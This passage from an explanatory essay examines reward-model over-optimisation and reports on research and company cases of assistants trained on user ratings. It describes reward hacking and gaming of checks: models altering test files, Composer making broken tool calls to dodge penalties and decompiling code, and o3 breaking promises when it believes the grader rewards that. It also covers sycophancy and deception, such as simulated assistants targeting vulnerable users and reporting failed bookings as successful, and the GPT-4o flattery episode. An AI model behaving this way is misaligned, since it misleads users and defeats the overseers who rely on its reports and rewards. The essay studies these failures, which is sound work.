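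Testing the reward model on more answers of up to 100 words would not have revealed the problem, because its predictions for those answers are nearly perfect. The errors become large only after training has moved the assistant's answers outside that range. Gao and colleagues had seen this with real models, which began writing very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

Length can also mislead a reward model even when all the answers are familiar. If well-informed answers tend to be both longer and better, the model may learn to reward length itself, and an assistant can then earn more reward by padding its answers. Their value stays flat, much as it does when a company selects for random error.

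### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring these effects with human raters would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

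They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model, and wrote $d$ for its square root. For best-of-n selection this divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.4 for ten drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. The gold score $R$, measured from the starting model's average, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

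Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately to each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast value rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. This $\beta$ is neither the weight on a signal nor the penalty on change.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the reward model picks from about 1,400 drafts. Losing the entire gain would take some 200 billion drafts, far more than anyone will sample. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the distance keeps growing. Its curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance.

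Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores declined less under optimisation. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Enlarging the assistant from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to over-optimisation, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

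In these experiments, the KL penalty, which developers use widely, did not raise the gold score that a model reached at a given distance. It worked like stopping the training early, which helps only if someone knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

They also estimated what a company would gain by pausing to collect new labels and train a new reward model. If the company splits the same distance into $k$ rounds, the formula gives a final gold score higher by $\beta d\ln k$. They did not test the calculation's assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Even if that assumption holds, fresh labels would offset only the losses in the $\beta$ term, and selection for random error would continue.

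### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall has appeared in methods that skip the reward model and train an assistant directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods, replacing the gold score with the share of comparisons a model won, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which has the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either exact curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

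*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection over-optimises once $n$ is large, if the reward model's error stays fixed.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of value among answers and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. In their model, the gain in value cannot exceed

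$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ comes from the limited number of answers to choose from. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the value of each answer could do no better than pick the best, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

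Logarithms grow slowly, so extra data adds little to the possible gain. If every answer suited every prompt, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most $3.8\sigma$ and 300,000 comparisons at most $5.2\sigma$, so five hundred times as much data raises the maximum by 37%. A company that collects more ratings can let its assistant move further from the starting model, but the safe distance grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of ratings. If the assistant moves further than that, the company risks training it on the reward model's mistakes.

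Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

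These results share a limitation with those of 2022, since a model still stood in for the human raters. Aouad and colleagues also chose among or reweighted finished answers rather than training an assistant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A better reward model reduces the errors these curves describe, but if raters themselves prefer flattery, it will predict that preference more accurately.

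### What raters reward besides value

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why a thumbs-up may not reflect an answer's value. People like answers that support their existing views. They rate an answer soon after reading it, but bad advice may not cause harm until much later. They also can't see everything an assistant does, so they may not know that a booking failed.

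People's liking for agreement is the easiest of these to study in an experiment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants affirm users. Across 11 models, the assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases on average.

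Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how people respond. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

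| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute, varying the tone | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title covers the first and third experiments and reports a 9% difference in rated quality in both. Whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether participants believed a human had written the reply, made no significant difference to the effects on their judgement.

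Training can amplify a small, consistent preference like this 9% premium, as it did with the warm closing lines in the landlord drafts.

The experiments are strong evidence that people give higher ratings for affirmation, but weaker evidence that the sycophantic replies were worse for them. The researchers measured people's intentions towards the other person and did not follow the relationships afterwards. In the imagined disputes, strangers on Reddit had decided who was right, and in the live chats some participants may have been in the right.

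### Approval of disempowering conversations

Ratings that ordinary users left on Anthropic's assistant show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the assistant, or act against their own values. In typical cases, the assistant confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them or scripts a user's messages to a romantic partner word for word.

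Even the most common kind of severe case, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude conversations. To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and a language model classified each one. For all three kinds of potential, moderate and severe cases had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

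The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but it remained above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This is probably because users who had acted against their values or adopted such a judgement often expressed regret, while people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. Regret was also one of the signs that the classifier looked for, so some of the low approval results from the method itself. Thumbs ratings can therefore carry information about harm that users notice during the conversation, but they may be misleading about harm that users don't notice.

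The comparison does not show that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who seek affirmation may rate more generously whatever answer they get.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They generated 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick among them. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Training on a broader goal than user approval may have weakened the bias found in the raw ratings, but the reward model still did not select against disempowering answers.

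### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training an assistant directly on feedback with faults of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the assistant held thousands of conversations, the simulated users reacted, and the researchers trained the assistant on the most positive and most negative reactions.

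They built four settings, and the assistant learned to exploit the feedback in each:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing no mention of an error | To report a booking that had failed as successful |
| Advice on a risky action | A good short-term experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
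| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model almost never behaved this way in three of the four settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward the assistant for encouraging harmful wishes. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background information did not describe the users as gullible.

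Even a small group of vulnerable users matters. Suppose 98% of users are sensible and give +1 for good advice and −1 for bad, while the other 2% are vulnerable and do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of $0.98-0.02=0.96$, and giving everyone bad advice gets −0.96. An assistant that can tell the groups apart gets 1.00 by giving good advice to sensible users and bad advice to vulnerable ones. The average rises by only 0.04, but the whole increase comes from harming vulnerable people. Every user now gives +1, so the ratings contain no information about which answers were harmful.

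Such narrow behaviour is hard to find with general tests. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. The researchers tried adding standard safety data, but even when it made up 75% of the training material, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, while scores on the public tests improved. They also tried having GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before training the model. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about failed bookings to a subtler tactic, talking users out of making the trip.

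Experiments with simulated users can show that this kind of feedback is enough to produce manipulation. The assistant learned to find vulnerable people through ordinary optimisation, without being instructed to look for them. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users reacted, the experiments cannot show how many real users give such feedback, how consistently they do so, or whether an assistant could recognise them from what they type. The researchers also describe the risky-advice setting as unrealistic.

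Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users behave like this. That is a fair answer to doubts about the average user, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real product, where other rewards compete with user ratings. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o and Meta's trial of Love reactions are better evidence of the effect's size.

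### Human evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment with real people. According to Williams and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead paid evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators approved wrong answers more often after the models had been trained this way.

Unlike the overrated drafts in best-of-n selection, these answers misled the people who supply the labels. To illustrate the effect on informativeness, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, both before and after training. Before training, evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After training, they still approve 80% of the correct answers but 50% of the wrong ones. Approval has risen from 55% to 65%, which looks like progress, but informativeness has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10.

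The stakes in this experiment were lower than in the simulations, but Williams and colleagues argue that it probably understates the risk of training on ordinary users' feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas it can tell a lot about what a user wants to hear from that user's messages.

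### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can learn to exploit ratings without knowing that anyone is scoring it. But some models form beliefs about the grader (whatever process scores their output) and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls acting on such beliefs reward-seeking.

A model that tries to please its grader is difficult to tell apart from one that tries to do what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader and the developers agree. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one behaviour and its leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences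 were swapped. If each copy then favours the behaviour its grader rewards, the model's beliefs about the grader are driving its behaviour.

The researchers ran this test on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish the job.

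| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it thought the grader was rewarding honesty. Across 14 tests of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership also grew on average during training. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

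Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. In a test of coding style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model shifted by 86.

This evidence is limited. The rise during training comes from a single run, the tasks were mostly short programming problems, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some of them. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Most importantly for user feedback, the grader in these documents was an automated code checker. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on simple habits of pleasing people when it chats.

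If reward-seeking did carry over to ratings, models could work out what raters like and apply it to prompts unlike any in their training, instead of discovering each trick by trial and error. Gao and colleagues excluded such deliberate exploitation from their curves because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. Audits would also become less reliable, since a model that recognised an expert audit could give the experts what they wanted and go on flattering everyone else.

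## What companies found when they trained on live user feedback

Experiments with simulated users don't show how far an assistant exploits feedback in a real product. Meta, OpenAI and the coding-tool company Cursor have each described training a model on live feedback from their users. Each company found that the measures it was tracking improved, but that the model also learned unwanted behavior.

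### Meta's trial of Love reactions

Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts after checking how well several reactions predicted retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Among users with similar first-day activity, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

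Ten percentage points is far larger than any increase in the trial. The largest, 28%, raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. If the same relationship held for so small a change, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%. Hearts may help distinguish devoted users from indifferent ones, but these figures give little reason to expect that extra hearts will keep people using the assistant.

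Before anyone trained an assistant on it, the reward model was good at predicting hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score answers from ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. But Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so this result doesn't show how well the reward model works once an assistant has learned to exploit it. It also doesn't show how well the reward model predicts the value of an answer. The researchers found that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

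They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in hearts implied by the reward model's scores | – | 18% | 33% |
| Actual rise in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
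| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions received fewer extra hearts than their scores predicted, as one would expect if training had started to exploit the reward model's errors. The trial was too small to confirm the shortfall, because both predictions fall within the margin of error for the actual rise, which is about 1% to 19% at the lower weight and 19% to 37% at the higher one.

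The helpfulness losses were measured with a second reward model, which Meta trained on expert annotators' choices. Its Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a percentage change depends on where the scale starts. At the higher weight, the average score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. If the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the untouched version's answer about 56% of the time at the higher weight and about 52% at the lower. The share of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts also rose, from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions. Han and colleagues note that users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one.

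### Why saying goodbye paid

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, although the pleasant conversation probably explained both. An assistant trained on the reward model's scores could then say goodbye even when the conversation had not gone well.

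At the higher weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues found the pattern by reading answers from the three versions side by side, then measured how often it occurred. They limited the problem by trying several weights and recommending the lower one. They also suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

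Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% rise. They became about 2 percentage points more common, and if each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer assistant may have helped some of those users, while others may have received encouragement when they needed criticism, and counting hearts doesn't distinguish the two cases.

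Han and colleagues did not test whether hearts still predicted retention after training. They could have repeated their retention analysis separately for users of each version. A weaker relationship among users of the heavily trained version would have been direct evidence that a heart had become less informative, at least about retention. The trial probably had too few hearts for this, since users give only about a thousand hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues mention that exploitation may trade long-term engagement for short-term approval, but they leave training on retention or trust to future work.

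### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By 27 April the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training responds to the weighted total of all the rewards, so adding a new reward can reduce the main one's influence without changing it.

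Suppose the main reward takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. If the main reward makes up 70% of the total reward and the thumbs reward 30%, flattery lowers the total by 0.2 points and training discourages it. Now suppose two changes each cut the main reward's share by 12.5 percentage points. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the total by 0.075 points. With both, the main reward's share falls to 45%, flattery raises the total by 0.05 points and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they fit its account that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

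Later reporting puts more of the blame on user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the teams investigating the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Users' tastes may have influenced the model through more than thumbs ratings. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of side-by-side comparisons by ChatGPT users.

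In the newsletter Interconnects AI, Lambert suggests that sycophancy is likely when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Ordinary users almost always rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who shares their own business plan has a reason to enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, which a paid rater reading a stranger's plan does not have.

### Why the tests approved the release

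OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful, and A/B tested those on users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test could not have detected this kind of exploitation, because it largely measured the same approval that training had raised. If flattery increases thumbs-up clicks in training, it should also increase them in the test. Measuring retention would not have exposed the problem either, because HH improved that too. Even if Han and colleagues had followed their users for longer and found that more of them stayed, the GPT-4o case would be a reason not to treat this as proof of better answers.

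OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, though Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022. The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to HH. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, felt that it was off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because of its positive results with users, a decision the company later called wrong.

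After OpenAI released the update, its most vocal users immediately complained about unearned flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A question like this tests for flattery, because the person asking already knows the honest answer and does not want praise.

OpenAI rolled back to an update from late March, known as GG, which was still somewhat sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. An A/B test can miss this problem because it only compares a new model with the current one, so it will show no change if both flatter users equally.

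Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The reporters did not trace these cases to any one update or reward, so the cases can't be used to measure the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI said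 it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of either.

The clearest change to training came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the model's documentation, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. This is strong evidence that a company can reduce a fault it has learned to measure. But a model could exploit this reward, like any other, by learning to avoid the phrases that the score penalises while still telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI would need a separate check to rule this out.

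Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under this kind of pressure may find it harder to limit how much weight it gives users' approval in training.

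### Cursor's accepted suggestions

Cursor sold a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*). The product has been called Grok Build since November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

One of its features, Tab, suggests the next edit while a programmer is typing. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trained it on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so feedback was never scarce. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

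$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounted for the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor released a new version to users and collected their reactions every one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss, which is useful but a smaller improvement than one might expect from a 28% rise in the acceptance rate.

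GitHub had more trouble with acceptance rate. It originally optimised Copilot for this measure, and its post *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub added a measure of how many suggested characters programmers accept and then keep. When an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with comments, GitHub penalised unnecessary ones. This shows how a correction for short suggestions can still allow overly long ones, although GitHub does not say that the rewards during reinforcement learning came from users.

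### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole coding tasks, had a more complicated reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described how Cursor could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company turned billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from user interactions into rewards, updated the model and checked it on internal tests before release.

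Cursor's speed also let it train almost entirely on reactions to the current model. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Meta, by contrast, trained its reward model on reactions to an older assistant and then used it to score a new one, whose answers could differ from anything users had seen.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and responses took 10.3% less time. Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error for these figures or publish the weight of each part of the reward.

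In their first example of an exploit, Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the company originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call, so a broken call let the model avoid a negative reward.

Discarding broken calls can raise the average reward even when the model completes fewer tasks. Suppose Composer attempts 100 tasks, completes all 60 easy ones and 10 of the 40 hard ones, and receives 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Its average reward is 0.40. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task and Cursor discards those cases, only the 60 successes remain and the average rises to 1.00, although the model has completed ten fewer tasks. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, that lowers the average for making broken calls to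 0.20, so the model again does better by trying the hard tasks.

The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because programmers do want clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the proportion of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had let the training continue. Staff noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits, though they do not give the new formula.

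Tab's reward creates the same opportunity, since showing no suggestion always earns zero. This is intended because an unwanted suggestion interrupts someone who is typing. But a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug is waiting for an answer, and a needless question wastes their time, which the reward did not measure.

### Which exploits were easy to see

A simple program can count farewells, broken tool calls and missing edits. Once someone thinks to count them, they can compare versions of the assistant in an afternoon. Sycophancy took longer to establish because the same sentence of praise may be accurate for one business plan and absurd for another, so a company has to judge the content of the answer.

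The remedies differed for a related reason. There is no sign that broken tool calls pleased Cursor's users. The problem was how the company converted their behaviour into a reward, which it could fix. Meta's problem with farewells was similar, since a heart left at the end of a good chat was sincere, but the reward model turned it into a misleading score. With GPT-4o, the approval itself was the problem. Users really did prefer the flattering answers when they rated them, so recording their preferences more accurately would not have removed the incentive to flatter.

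Signals that depend on later events seem to have held up better. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to another feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error report was not. In both cases, the user may have run the code before giving the signal, so the signal can reflect whether the code works, which flattery doesn't change.

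Neither Heule and Katz nor Jackson and colleagues report an agent exploiting code persistence, but this is limited evidence that the measure is hard to exploit. Code can survive because nobody has looked at it, and an agent could improve its Keep Rate by making only small, safe edits. Persistence also rose in Composer's A/B test, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether it was part of the reward, so it may not have been an independent check.

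Delay alone doesn't protect such a signal, because users also have to find out whether the answer was good. Daily return rates also depend on later behaviour, yet they rose for HH. A programmer usually discovers that a function doesn't work, but someone who has received bad advice about a relationship may never find out. In the ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, approval stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs without noticing.

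None of the three companies published how well its signal correlated with an independent audit before and after training. That comparison would settle whether later signals have an advantage. The argument that they do is based on the exploits that companies have reported and on a plausible mechanism.

### Why published cases may not be typical

The published record seems to understate the problem, partly because companies decide which experiments to describe. Han and colleagues and the Cursor researchers were presenting methods they considered successful, and a method that produced only exploitation would have been less likely to become a paper or a company blog post. Their accounts also include only the exploits that staff noticed.

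OpenAI explained what went wrong with the GPT-4o update because the failure was public and embarrassing. In the same explanation, it said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is often useful. Many other updates trained on feedback may have gone without incident and received no such account. The episode is therefore good evidence that severe exploitation of user feedback can affect hundreds of millions of people, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

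Teams that anticipate the problem may also produce little evidence of it. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes push notifications for videos. Its developers tried reinforcement learning and methods that train directly on preferences. They saw that users clicked more when a notification mentioned a celebrity or a specific number, and that training could make the model favour such details until it invented them. They postponed reinforcement learning to a later version and meanwhile used a reward model only to choose among finished drafts. This gives the model fewer ways to exploit clicks, though the selection can still favour drafts with names and numbers.

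### The case for continuing to use live feedback

Companies have good reasons to want live user feedback even though assistants can learn to exploit it. Jackson and colleagues point out that programmers are harder to simulate than their computers, which developers can reproduce quite faithfully. Han and colleagues similarly argue that paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Training an assistant without live feedback would keep it from exploiting users' reactions, but it would still be optimised for someone else's guess about what users need.

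Live tests can also catch code that looks correct to an automated grader but works poorly for a developer, Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. Cursor looks for several measures moving in the same direction rather than relying on one. Research outside the company supports using such data for evaluation. In a study of more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) combined user ratings with a model's predictions of satisfaction. This narrowed the margins of error by 40% compared with a standard A/B test, a gain that would otherwise take nearly three times as much data.

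The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on video recommendation, comes closest to a direct test of training on live reactions. It compares training on a reward model with training on users' actual responses. Watch time rose by 0.54% with the reward model and 0.61% with direct feedback, and video views rose by 0.51% and 0.65% respectively. The developers argue that direct feedback reduces reward hacking because there is no intermediate model to exploit. The comparison also favours direct feedback because limited computing power had restricted the reward-model method to 1% of users. More importantly, watch time and views measure engagement, so they can show that direct feedback increases engagement more, but not that viewers were better off.

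Replacing user feedback with automatic tests would not end exploitation either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training in which the model had to rebuild deleted features and was rewarded for passing tests. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring, and it routinely monitors its models during training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding rewards when the model developed unwanted habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

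Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that live users make cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real people who need working software will object, so each attempted exploit becomes a bug report that helps the company improve its reward. Cursor's two examples partly support this, although staff discovered the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate, not from users' complaints.

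The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. Users can often check for themselves whether code does what they want, and the company can learn from an angry message or a deleted edit when it doesn't. Users are less likely to complain about flattery. Those in the GPT-4o A/B test preferred the flattering version, and their approval helped to get it released. Complaints from other users later helped to expose the problem, as Jackson and colleagues would expect, but the update was already public by then.

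## How users' rating standards and habits drift

Users change as well as assistants, so ratings can shift after an update for reasons unrelated to it, although the company will naturally credit or blame the update. Some users have tried better assistants elsewhere, new people have arrived with different questions, and months of use may have altered what people want from an answer. These changes can affect what a thumbs-up means even if no model is exploiting the ratings.

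### Reputation inflation in online marketplaces

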